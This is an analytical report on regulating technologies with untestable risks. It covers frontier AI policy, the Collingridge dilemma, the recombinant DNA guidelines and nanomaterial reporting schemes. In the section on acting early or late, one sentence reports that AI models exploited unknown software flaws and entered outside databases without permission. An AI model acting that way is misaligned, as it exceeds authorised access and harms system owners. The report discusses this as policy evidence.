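# Regulating AI technologies whose risks cannot yet be tested or disclosed

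## What it means that a risk cannot be tested or disclosed

Safety regulation normally requires companies to measure a product's risks and report the results to a regulator. To sell a vaccine in the United States, for example, a company must run clinical studies and give the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow sales. Some technologies spread before scientists have an accepted way to measure their dangers and before any law requires developers to disclose what they know about those dangers. This was true of recombinant DNA in the 1970s and later of engineered nanomaterials and automated vehicles. At the end of 2026 it is largely true of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, although the first disclosure laws are now in force.

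Governments and companies usually take some action in the meantime. They have tried pledges, company safety frameworks, technical standards, compulsory disclosure and outside audits, sometimes years before anyone could say how large the risk was. Whether these measures can work depends a good deal on why the information is missing.

### The measurement gap and the disclosure gap

A measurement gap exists when no validated evaluation can show how large a risk is. An evaluation is a test or study meant to measure what a technology can do or how likely it is to cause harm. New York City ran into this gap when it passed a law, due to take effect in January 2023, requiring bias audits of the AI tools that employers use in hiring. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city delayed enforcement twice because of the volume of public comments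 and requests to clarify what an audit had to contain. The final rule, issued in April 2023, used an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.8. This ratio is easy to compute but may not measure discrimination, since researchers define fairness in several ways and have proved that a tool generally cannot satisfy some of those definitions at once.

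A disclosure gap exists when someone holds relevant information and no law makes them share it. HireVue, a large vendor of AI hiring software, announced in 2021 that its software had passed a civil rights audit. An outside firm had conducted the audit, but HireVue appears to have kept its scope narrow, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The evidence existed, but job applicants and regulators had no right to see it.

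The lack of tests and the lack of disclosure reinforce each other. A disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to give the public or an authority information about risks or incidents, has to specify something that companies can report. US federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessments call for developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks, but Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee which impacts are likely or how serious they will be. Opponents of regulation use this difficulty in their arguments. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes objections raised in a public consultation. One commenter opposed any outside audit of hiring tools for now, arguing that mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias did not yet exist.

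Lack of disclosure also makes testing harder, because outsiders cannot improve an evaluation without access to the systems, the data and the record of failures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as among those who see leaderboards, technical reports, incident reports and news coverage but cannot observe a model's capabilities directly. The public scores they rely on also become less reliable once developers optimize for a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), because the scores stop tracking what they were meant to measure. One remedy is to keep part of the test secret. In the paper's simulation with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers, secrecy brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but pushed them further apart on a few. A simulation this stylized can only suggest hypotheses about real markets,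 but it gives a reason to doubt that better test design will be enough while outsiders see little except the scores.

If evaluation methods had to exist before regulators could require evaluations, the two gaps might never close. NTIA argued that requiring independent evaluations, where the risk warrants it, would itself encourage people to build better ones. The history of accounting offers some support. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but the United States standardized its accounting only in the twentieth, when regulators made audits compulsory for public companies after the crash of 1929. The parallel is imperfect because accountants already measured in money, while the risk of a catastrophe has no agreed unit. Incident reporting is an easier option. A company tells an authority when a system has caused or nearly caused harm, and describing what happened is much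 simpler than predicting what might. Guha and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting for AI, modeled on the FDA's database of adverse drug events. Some harms, however, are hard to notice or to trace to a system even afterwards.

### Acting early or acting late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the effects are coming and can still change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows which changes to make. Later, in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's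 example was the automobile. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problem of leaded gasoline. Seventy years later everyone could see the damage, but cities, industries and habits had grown up around the car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's risks are hard to know early on. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as companies deploy it, scale it up and work it into social and economic life. That same process makes the technology hard to change.

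Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless answer, so he looked for decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice: keeping several technical options open, choosing systems whose performance suffers little from error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. They complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

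One weakness of the remedies is that flexibility costs money, and Croy points out that nobody can estimate how much in the early period, when Collingridge most wants people to invest in it. An engineer who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy responds that people are not this ignorant about most technologies. In 1990 people could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 had forecast those of the car. With such partial knowledge, it makes sense to develop some options that are easy to correct, without requiring every project to be.

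Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, observes that a technology's early consequences may be poorly known to everyone or known only to the people closely involved in developing it. A disclosure duty can bring what developers know to regulators while the technology is still easy to change. But if nobody knows the consequences, the duty will only produce paperwork, and the money would be better spent on research.

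AI policy has its own version of the problem, the "evidence dilemma". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change. Here the law can become hard to change too, so a rule that legislators can easily revise has some of the same appeal as a machine that engineers can easily modify. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which adopts an approach from the state's 2025 policy report, aims to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use in later laws.

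How much weight each side deserves depends on one's view of past alarms. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010, when Craig Venter's company announced a synthetic life form, Congress held a hearing and commentators warned of home-made pathogens, but the disasters did not come. They see the same pattern in the alarm of 2023 over an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots gave students without scientific training information about potential pandemic pathogens. They found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers, so it was unclear how much risk the chatbots added. That was a fair reason for patience in 2024, but it is a weaker one now. Singer and colleagues, writing in November 2026, report that AI models have found previously unknown software flaws, exploited them, and entered outside databases without permission. Those incidents concern computer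 security and aren't evidence about bioweapons, but they show that some hypothetical risks can become real within a couple of years.

### The responses and the knowledge they require

A **moratorium** is a temporary halt to developing or using a technology. A plausible fear is enough to start one, but ending it is harder because someone has to decide what would count as proof that work can safely resume.

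Under **voluntary reporting**, a government invites companies to share what they know. Officials need only a rough idea of what to ask for, but the companies with the most worrying results have the least reason to reply. Without a common method, the companies' answers may also be impossible to compare.

**Company rules** range from voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law requires a company to make or keep, to safety frameworks, which are published accounts of which severe AI risks a company will assess and what it will do at given levels of risk. A company can write these rules without waiting for scientific agreement, but to follow them it needs an evaluation good enough to tell when it has reached a given level. Some of these rules may also be pre-emptive self-regulation, which an industry adopts to make a law less likely or milder.

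Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards. No one has to measure the risk in advance, but the injured party must later prove a case, often with evidence that the other side holds. For example, in US discrimination law, a job applicant may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative, which is hard when the hiring tool is a trade secret. Courts and legislators must also decide whether the developer of a model or the business that deployed it is liable.

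The remaining responses require more work from the state. Guha and colleagues distinguish between technical and institutional feasibility, and a proposal can lack either one. It is technically feasible if experts agree on a method for carrying it out, and institutionally feasible if the government has the staff, expertise and powers to run it.

**Compulsory disclosure** makes companies give information about risks or incidents to the public or to an authority. It requires less agreement among legislators than most regulation does. Legislators who cannot agree that the harms of police facial recognition outweigh its benefits, and so cannot ban it, may still agree that the public ought to know which police departments use it. However, a law can ask for information that nobody can collect, such as a reliable explanation of why a complex model gave a particular answer. Someone also has to check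 the information that is reported. When a US executive order of 2020 told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, at best half of the agencies with such uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning. A government that could not get complete inventories from its own agencies is unlikely to get accurate reports from companies unless it can verify them.

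Registration is a narrower form of disclosure, in which developers file details of their models with the government, usually before they may operate them. It requires a rule for which models must be registered. Several proposals single out models that could cause a catastrophe, but researchers had no agreed standard for quantifying that risk when Guha and colleagues wrote. Regulators can instead set a threshold for something measurable, such as the amount of computation used in training. That threshold goes out of date as smaller models improve, and a model below it may match the capabilities of those above it once users retrain it or connect it to other software.

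**Licensing** forbids an activity until a regulator grants permission, so the regulator needs a standard for approval in advance. Of the options listed, it requires the most knowledge. Crash tests work because engineers know what real crashes look like, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. The regulator must also decide which of the model's frequent updates require a new application. Licensing is still possible for AI with a defined use. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, each with a specific medical purpose against which the agency could judge it.

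An **audit** is an independent examination of a company's systems, records or claims against stated requirements. It needs criteria that two auditors would apply in the same way. Even long-established fields can fall short of this. Health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. An audit also needs access and independence. Randomized trials of environmental audits found that auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds than when the audited company paid them. AI auditing has had a less promising start. Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software, framed the questions for its own outside audit and then lobbied for the New York City law that required such audits.

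Licensing and audit both rely on **technical standards**, agreed written specifications of how to build, test or manage something, usually drafted by a standards body. Standards can supply the missing criteria, but they require a body of research and then consensus among people with competing interests. US agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A standard for fingerprint ridges appeared in 1986 and one for live scans in 1993, but US airports and visa offices did not begin collecting ten fingerprints until 2008. Because AI models, unlike fingerprints, keep changing, a standard for testing them could be obsolete by the time its drafters agree.

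Guha and colleagues conclude that the United States should be cautious about heavy regulation of AI and concentrate first on learning about emerging risks and overseeing outside auditors. The obstacles they describe are real. More money and staff would remove some of the institutional ones, but no budget can guarantee an agreed measure of catastrophic risk by a fixed date. The article deliberately sets aside whether Congress could pass any of these measures.

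### Five questions for each case

The history of a technology can show which obstacles gave way and what moved them. Five questions allow a comparison between cases as far apart as gene splicing in the 1970s and frontier AI in 2026:

1. What could not be measured? It might be the size of the hazard, its likelihood, or whether a precaution worked.
2. What stayed private? This separates facts that developers knew and kept to themselves from facts that nobody had.
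3. What came first: a moratorium, a promise, a company's own rules, a technical standard or a law?
4. Who checked, who paid them, and what were they allowed to see?
5. What law followed, if any, and how much of it came from the earlier voluntary arrangement?

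## Recombinant DNA: scientists' rules that came before any law

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually grew it in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned Berg to object that a hybrid grown in a gut bacterium might spread to people. Berg postponed that part of the work. Neither knew how likely the hybrid was to spread, because nobody had tested it.

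### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made joining DNA much easier. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In a letter released on July 18, 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. It admitted that it had few data and was judging potential rather than demonstrated risk. According to the National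 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested.

The pause was meant to last until an international meeting, which Berg organized at the Asilomar conference center in California on February 24–27, 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs the meeting from the tape recordings, though Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH later in 1975 and so had a stake in how the story was told. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States, and Berg made the final choice of whom to invite. Sixteen journalists could listen if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

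The scientists disagreed about nearly every detail. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed biological containment, the idea that did most to move the discussion forward. Researchers would work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability, and one remarked that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Shortly before noon the next day, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement. Four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, who had helped to write the 1974 letter, and Stanley Cohen, who complained that he had not seen the final wording. A day later the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement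 as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Containment levels for a guessed hazard

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) based *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they ranked experiments by what they already knew. If two bacteria already exchanged genes in nature, joining their DNA called for only minimal precautions. DNA from mammals and birds ranked as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. For the time being, they ruled out experiments with toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or cultures of more than ten liters that could make harmful products.

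The NIH guidelines of June 23, 1976 turned this into a stricter, detailed code. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that because the hazards were "conjectural and speculative", containment was to start high and be lowered only when substantial information justified it. Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* received a physical grade and a biological grade. The physical grades ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, through P2 and P3, with safety cabinets and lowered air pressure, to P4, an isolated maximum-security facility. The biological grades ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the gut, with standard plasmids or viruses. EK2 required researchers to weaken the system further and show in laboratory tests that at most about one in a hundred million bacteria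 could keep the inserted DNA alive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required confirmation in animals.

The EK2 test measured how well the barrier worked, which scientists could do in 1976, though they could only guess at the danger behind it. Testing the barrier was a sensible way around the measurement gap, but the standard was demanding. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only a handful of EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

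The guess was also somewhat one-sided. Fredrickson's main regret in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* is that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough experts on infectious disease, who understood better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

### Who had to obey

The guidelines were not law, and most of their provisions were worded with "should". The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that they would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and that it expected others to adopt them. They had force because a researcher who ignored them could lose federal funding. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), written for the Congressional Research Service, an interagency committee soon persuaded the other federal agencies that funded such research to impose the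 same condition.

Private companies took no such money, so the condition did not apply to them. Most chose to comply and, according to the National Academies, followed the suggested procedures for getting projects approved. Seeking approval put trade secrets at risk, because the NIH had only limited power to protect those that a company submitted to its advisory committee. A company with a valuable new organism therefore had a reason to disclose little about it, and no law required it to disclose anything. The arrangement outlasted the controversy, and the table of contents of the guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) still lists a section headed "Voluntary Compliance".

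### Testing the feared hazard

People also feared the experiments that might settle the argument. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH planned a direct test, and in May 1977 opponents sued to stop it. In March 1978, a federal court refused to block the study.

Rowe, Martin and their colleagues used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumors in rodents. They inserted its DNA into plasmids, and in a companion study into a virus that infects bacteria, and grew the hybrids in *E. coli* K-12. They fed the material to mice or injected it, then tested the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies, a sensitive sign of infection. Ordinary polyoma virus served as the comparison. In the plasmid experiments, mice that received living bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Some other preparations, which contained two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end,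 did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

This was good evidence against one of the worst fears. The DNA of a highly infectious virus, once put into K-12, was less dangerous to mice than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled. But the test covered only one virus, one animal and one weakened bacterium. It could not show what would happen if gut bacteria carried a gene for a toxin or a hormone, or if someone released a modified organism outdoors.

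The published polyoma results also cannot explain the first relaxation of the rules, because they appeared in March 1979, after the revised guidelines had taken effect on January 2. The revisions exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. They owed more to expert reassessment, including a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, on whether the K-12 strain could turn into an epidemic germ. The NIH did not publish its plan for a wider program of risk assessment until April 1979. It relaxed the rules further after that, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, which was used in about 80% of all studies. By then, the polyoma results and years of uneventful laboratory work supported the change.

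Changing the rules had been harder than the scientists expected. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revision within six months but had no procedure for it, and that they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. They were hardly corrigible in Collingridge's sense. The 1978 version added a revision procedure, with public notice and open meetings.

### Why Congress passed nothing

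In early 1977 a federal law looked likely. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that some legislation would come, with only its scope and strictness in doubt. That spring the interagency committee concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced 12 bills. Some would have halted the research pending a risk assessment, while others would have licensed laboratories. The House's Recombinant DNA Act was more modest. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's discussion paper for a House subcommittee, presents it as a two-year interim measure applying the NIH safety requirements to both public and private work. The two leading bills, Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 and the House's H.R. 11192, both cleared committee but never reached a floor vote.

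One reason was that scientists lobbied hard. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation, reports that 137 participants at a June 1977 scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against the Kennedy bill. They also had new arguments. Sullivan observed at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that the bills were advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm became convinced the work was safe.

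The other dispute was over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state and local rules. Universities wanted it because they feared every town would set different restrictions. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from the House bill after an amendment weakened the override. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. The House bill eventually regained a strong override, but Kennedy's bill did not contain one.

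It is unclear how much the existing guidelines contributed to the failure. Most laboratories were already following them, which gave legislators a reason to wait, but the guidelines also supplied the text that several bills would have made compulsory. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed a narrower bill that would have required anyone outside the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. It contained no licensing or containment rules, and Congress took no action on it either.

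### The Cambridge ordinance

Local governments moved faster. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a citizens' review board. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

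The Cambridge city council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* by 9 votes to 0 on February 7, 1977. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. It required P3 experiments to use at least an EK2 system and banned anything the NIH ranked as more hazardous. Institutions had to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers and report unusual illnesses. A city committee could visit laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. If the NIH lowered the containment for an experiment below its 1976 level, the city committee still had to approve the change.

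The Cambridge rules did not drive companies away. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler finds that neighboring towns copied the rules, and that the people asking for them changed from left-wing activists and populist mayors to the state's biotechnology council and property developers. Clear local rules were evidently of some use to businesses that wanted to build laboratories without opposition.

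### The decision of 1986

Federal officials had begun looking for an alternative before the bills failed. When the revised guidelines came out in December 1978, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators such as the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research. By the mid-1980s companies had products to sell and wanted to test modified organisms outdoors, which the 1976 guidelines had prohibited. In June 1986 the White House issued a Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied mainly on existing statutes and divided products among agencies by their use. For example, drugs went to the FDA and microbial pesticides to the EPA.

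This avoided a new law, but it left agencies to settle the boundaries between their authorities. The government set up a five-agency coordinating committee in 1986. By 1990, Fredrickson reports, the EPA was refusing to attend until the committee was reformed.

### Flexible rules or a closed circle

Admirers regard the case as a success because scientists stopped work before anyone was hurt, began with strict rules, and loosened them as they learned more. None of the feared accidents had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote in 1991, but he warns against judging Asilomar by that, since the participants could not have known it. Caution may be right even if the danger turns out to be small, and a good outcome may be the result of luck rather than care.

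Critics object to who made the decisions. An open letter at Asilomar from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. One critic quoted in Time's *Doomsday* compared the biologists to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* adds that much of the risk estimate was speculative, which left room for the experts' own interests and beliefs to influence it.

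The critics are right about Asilomar, where Berg chose the participants and the lawyers' warnings pushed them to unite. Their complaint is weaker for the years that followed. Fredrickson held public hearings although the advisory committee was evidently disappointed, and at the end of 1978 the government added 14 members to that committee, six of them not biologists. The Cambridge board is the best evidence that outsiders would not have chosen very different safety rules, since its members heard both sides at length and settled on rules close to the NIH's. But they insisted that the rules legally bind private laboratories, which the scientists' own rules did not. When Cambridge extended its rules in 1981, Councilor Sandra Graham argued that private industry could not be left to regulate itself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Congress never made such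 rules binding on private laboratories in the rest of the country.

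## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting and the registers that followed

Engineered nanomaterials went on sale while regulators still knew little about them, whereas recombinant DNA work stayed mostly in laboratories during the argument over it. These materials have at least one dimension of about 1 to 100 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), and by the late 2000s companies were selling them in sunscreens, socks and tennis rackets. Britain and then the United States asked companies to send in what they knew about the risks. Few did, and several governments later made reporting compulsory.

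### Why the standard tests did not transfer

Toxicologists usually measure a dose by mass, such as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. This assumes that equal weights of the same chemical do roughly equal harm. The assumption can fail with nanoparticles, because chemical reactions happen at a particle's surface and small particles have far more surface for their weight. A gram of solid spheres 20 nanometers wide has 100 times as much surface as a gram of the same material in spheres 2,000 nanometers wide, and contains a million times as many particles. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research in 2010 and found evidence that surface area predicted the toxic response to inhaled particles better than mass did.

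Shape also matters, because some carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon, resemble asbestos fibers. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported that certain nanotubes injected into the abdominal cavity of mice caused reactions similar to those caused by some types of asbestos. The UK Government (2009) concluded that the nanotubes had reproduced one step on the way to mesothelioma, the cancer associated with asbestos, but that the experiment did not prove they cause the disease.

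Researchers could therefore learn little about one nanomaterial from results for another. Some early studies of nanotubes did not record their length, which researchers later found to be important, and scientists told GAO that a 10% change in a particle's size might alter its toxicity. Particles can also clump in air or water, so an animal may be exposed to something quite different from what the laboratory weighed out. Researchers had no models that predicted a nanomaterial's behavior from that of similar materials, as they had for ordinary chemicals.

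Chemicals laws relied on the same assumptions as the tests. In *An Overview of the Framework of Current Regulation affecting the Development*, a report for the British trade department, Frater, Stokes and colleagues (2006) found two recurring gaps in how the law covered nanomaterials. Many rules applied only above a certain weight or concentration, and others let a product through if it seemed equivalent to one already on the market. REACH, the main EU chemicals law, required registration only from one tonne a year. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but the agency decided what was new by molecular identity, regardless of particle size. Titanium dioxide was already on the official list, so a company could start making a nanoscale version without notifying the agency. Fullerenes, hollow spheres of carbon,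 did count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those of listed forms of carbon.

### The British scheme

The British environment department, Defra, consulted on a voluntary reporting scheme in March 2006 and received 37 replies. The department wanted to learn enough about the properties of nanomaterials to decide what controls the materials needed (Defra, 2006). It asked for data that companies and universities already had and did not require new tests. The scheme covered "free" particles, those not fixed in a solid, with two or more dimensions of up to 200 nanometers. Defra set this limit above the usual 100 because unusual effects can occur in larger particles and standards bodies had not yet agreed on a definition. It set no minimum production volume. The reporting form was long, but participants could fill in as much as they liked. Defra promised to keep their answers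 confidential unless they agreed otherwise.

Several respondents wanted the scheme to be compulsory from the start. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) supported a voluntary scheme as a quick way to gather information, but warned that the sample could be unrepresentative. If participation was poor, they wrote, Defra should make reporting compulsory "without delay". Defra answered that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion and that the voluntary option "does not delay the collecting of important risk data". The first argument was circular, because Defra planned to get much of that evidence from companies that did not have to report.

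The scheme opened in September 2006. Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, welcomed its flexibility in the Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*, saying that the paperwork should not deter innovation. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted only six reports by April 2007, though Defra believed at the time that companies were preparing more.

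By October 2007, Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme had received nine reports, and a government advisory committee had concluded that clearer guidance was needed to raise the number and quality of reports (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The total was still nine in May 2008, seven from industry and two from academia. Defra then arranged a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offered site visits to anyone who wanted help with a submission (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

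Most accounts of the scheme give a final total of 11, from Defra's seventh quarterly report, but the UK Government later put it at 13. Either number is very small for a two-year national effort. Defra had no list of producers, so it could not say what share of the industry the number represented.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended compulsory reporting. In June 2009 the UK Government leaned toward a revised voluntary scheme and said it would reconsider compulsory reporting if industry did not respond. The Government also rejected a proposal to make companies report any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous.

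### The American program

The United States began its voluntary program later and put more effort into it. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the notice that opened the program on January 28, described two parts. In the basic part, companies would report what they knew, or could reasonably find out, about each material's properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and about their safety precautions. In the in-depth part, they would work with the agency to plan and pay for new tests on a few representative materials. The agency aimed to receive the first reports within six months, because commenters had warned that participants in voluntary programs tend to wait until the end. It also said it would consider the early response when deciding whether to use its legal powers to collect information.

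The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the program at over 30 meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) shows that 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials by the end of July 2008, and 29 had reported on 123 materials by December 8. Seven more companies had promised to report. Only four joined the in-depth part of the program, to test carbon nanotubes and one other carbon nanoparticle. GAO later reported a total of 31 companies and 132 materials.

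Most submissions described the material, its uses and the precautions taken in handling it. Very few included studies of the material's toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Many of the materials existed only for research and development, so the submissions covered fewer products on sale than the total suggests.

The EPA nevertheless judged that the program "can be considered successful". It had obtained a considerable amount of data within a year and learned how companies protected their workers. It had also found several companies that should already have filed legal notices for their nanotubes and fullerenes. In the same report, the EPA conceded that companies had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market, and nearly two-thirds of the chemicals they were made from. It concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale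 materials".

In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, complained that the program covered a small fraction of materials, that it produced toxicity and environmental data for at most a few percent of them, and that companies had marked much of what they sent as confidential. Two participants had kept even their names secret. The EPA could not tell whether a company had reported all its materials or only the ones with reassuring data. In the release, Richard Denison, an EDF scientist who had served on the committee that advised the EPA on its approach, accused the agency of having "squandered precious time".

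### How much the program missed

The critics' percentages were based on uncertain totals. Denison, in *Nano Confessions*, first wrote that the program covered 123 of more than 1,600 commercial nanomaterials and 28 of 200 underlying chemicals. He then corrected the total for materials to more than 1,800 and the figures for chemicals to 34 of 238. His original conclusions still held, since the corrected figures put coverage at about 7% of materials and one in seven chemicals. The press release used another total, "more than 1,000" materials.

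They were uncertain because nobody had a list of nanomaterials on the American market. The EPA improvised one from two private databases. Nanowerk, a company, cataloged materials for sale, and the Wilson Center, a research institute, kept an inventory of consumer products whose makers appeared to claim nanoscale ingredients. Neither checked the claims, and Nanowerk did not separate commercial materials from those made for research. The EPA treated a chemical as commercial if Nanowerk listed at least five product forms of it, or if any product in the Wilson Center's inventory seemed to contain it. The EPA chose five as a starting point and invited comments on the threshold.

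This method identified 91 existing chemicals that were probably on the market in nanoscale form. Companies had reported on 28 of them, or 31%. For 13 of those 28, they had reported only research versions, so the program covered commercial production of 15 of the 91, or 16%. Denison's figure of one in seven came from a larger group that included chemicals used only in research. The EPA also based its comparison on the 106 materials reported by September 1, while Denison counted the 123 reported by December. The EPA left carbon nanotubes out of part of its comparison, although companies had reported them to the program.

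Coverage was low by every one of these counts. The more precise percentages depend on choices about what counts as a separate material and when it is on the market. A compulsory register would have removed much of this uncertainty, since companies would have had to tell the government what they were making.

### The turn to compulsory reporting

By early 2009 other governments were moving toward mandatory reporting. Denison (2009), in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, pointed to France, California and Canada. California wrote to several dozen companies, universities and research facilities that made or imported carbon nanotubes and gave them a year to send data, including any methods they had for detecting nanotubes in workplaces and the environment. The state was using mandatory disclosure to look for the test methods it lacked as well as information about the materials. Canada planned to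 require reports from anyone who had made or imported more than a kilogram of a nanomaterial in 2008, but the plan stalled for years.

France went furthest in requiring companies to report nanomaterials. Its government proposed in January 2009 that companies periodically report the identity, quantity and uses of nanoparticle substances. Parliament adopted the duty in 2010, and the first declarations were due in 2013. Anyone who produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of such a substance must file annually, and suppliers give their business customers a declaration number so that the authorities can trace the material through the supply chain. In the first round, hundreds of companies declared a total of about 500,000 tonnes. Much of this was material that industry had used for decades, such as carbon black and silica, so the tonnage is a poor measure of danger. The declaration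 does not require new safety tests. Denmark opened a register in 2014 and Belgium in 2016.

In the United States, the EPA told GAO in 2010 that it intended to propose three rules that December. The first would make companies notify the agency before making nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the official list. The second would require tests on 15 to 20 nanomaterials. The third would make companies report production volumes, manufacturing methods, exposures and existing safety studies. The EPA finalized only the third, in January 2017. It took effect that August and gave companies a year to report on the nanoscale materials they had recently made or processed. Companies planning to make a new one generally have to report 135 days before they start. They report only once for each material and do not have to run new tests. The rule exempts small businesses, and GAO had warned in 2010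 that such an exemption could leave out many of the startups developing nanomaterials.

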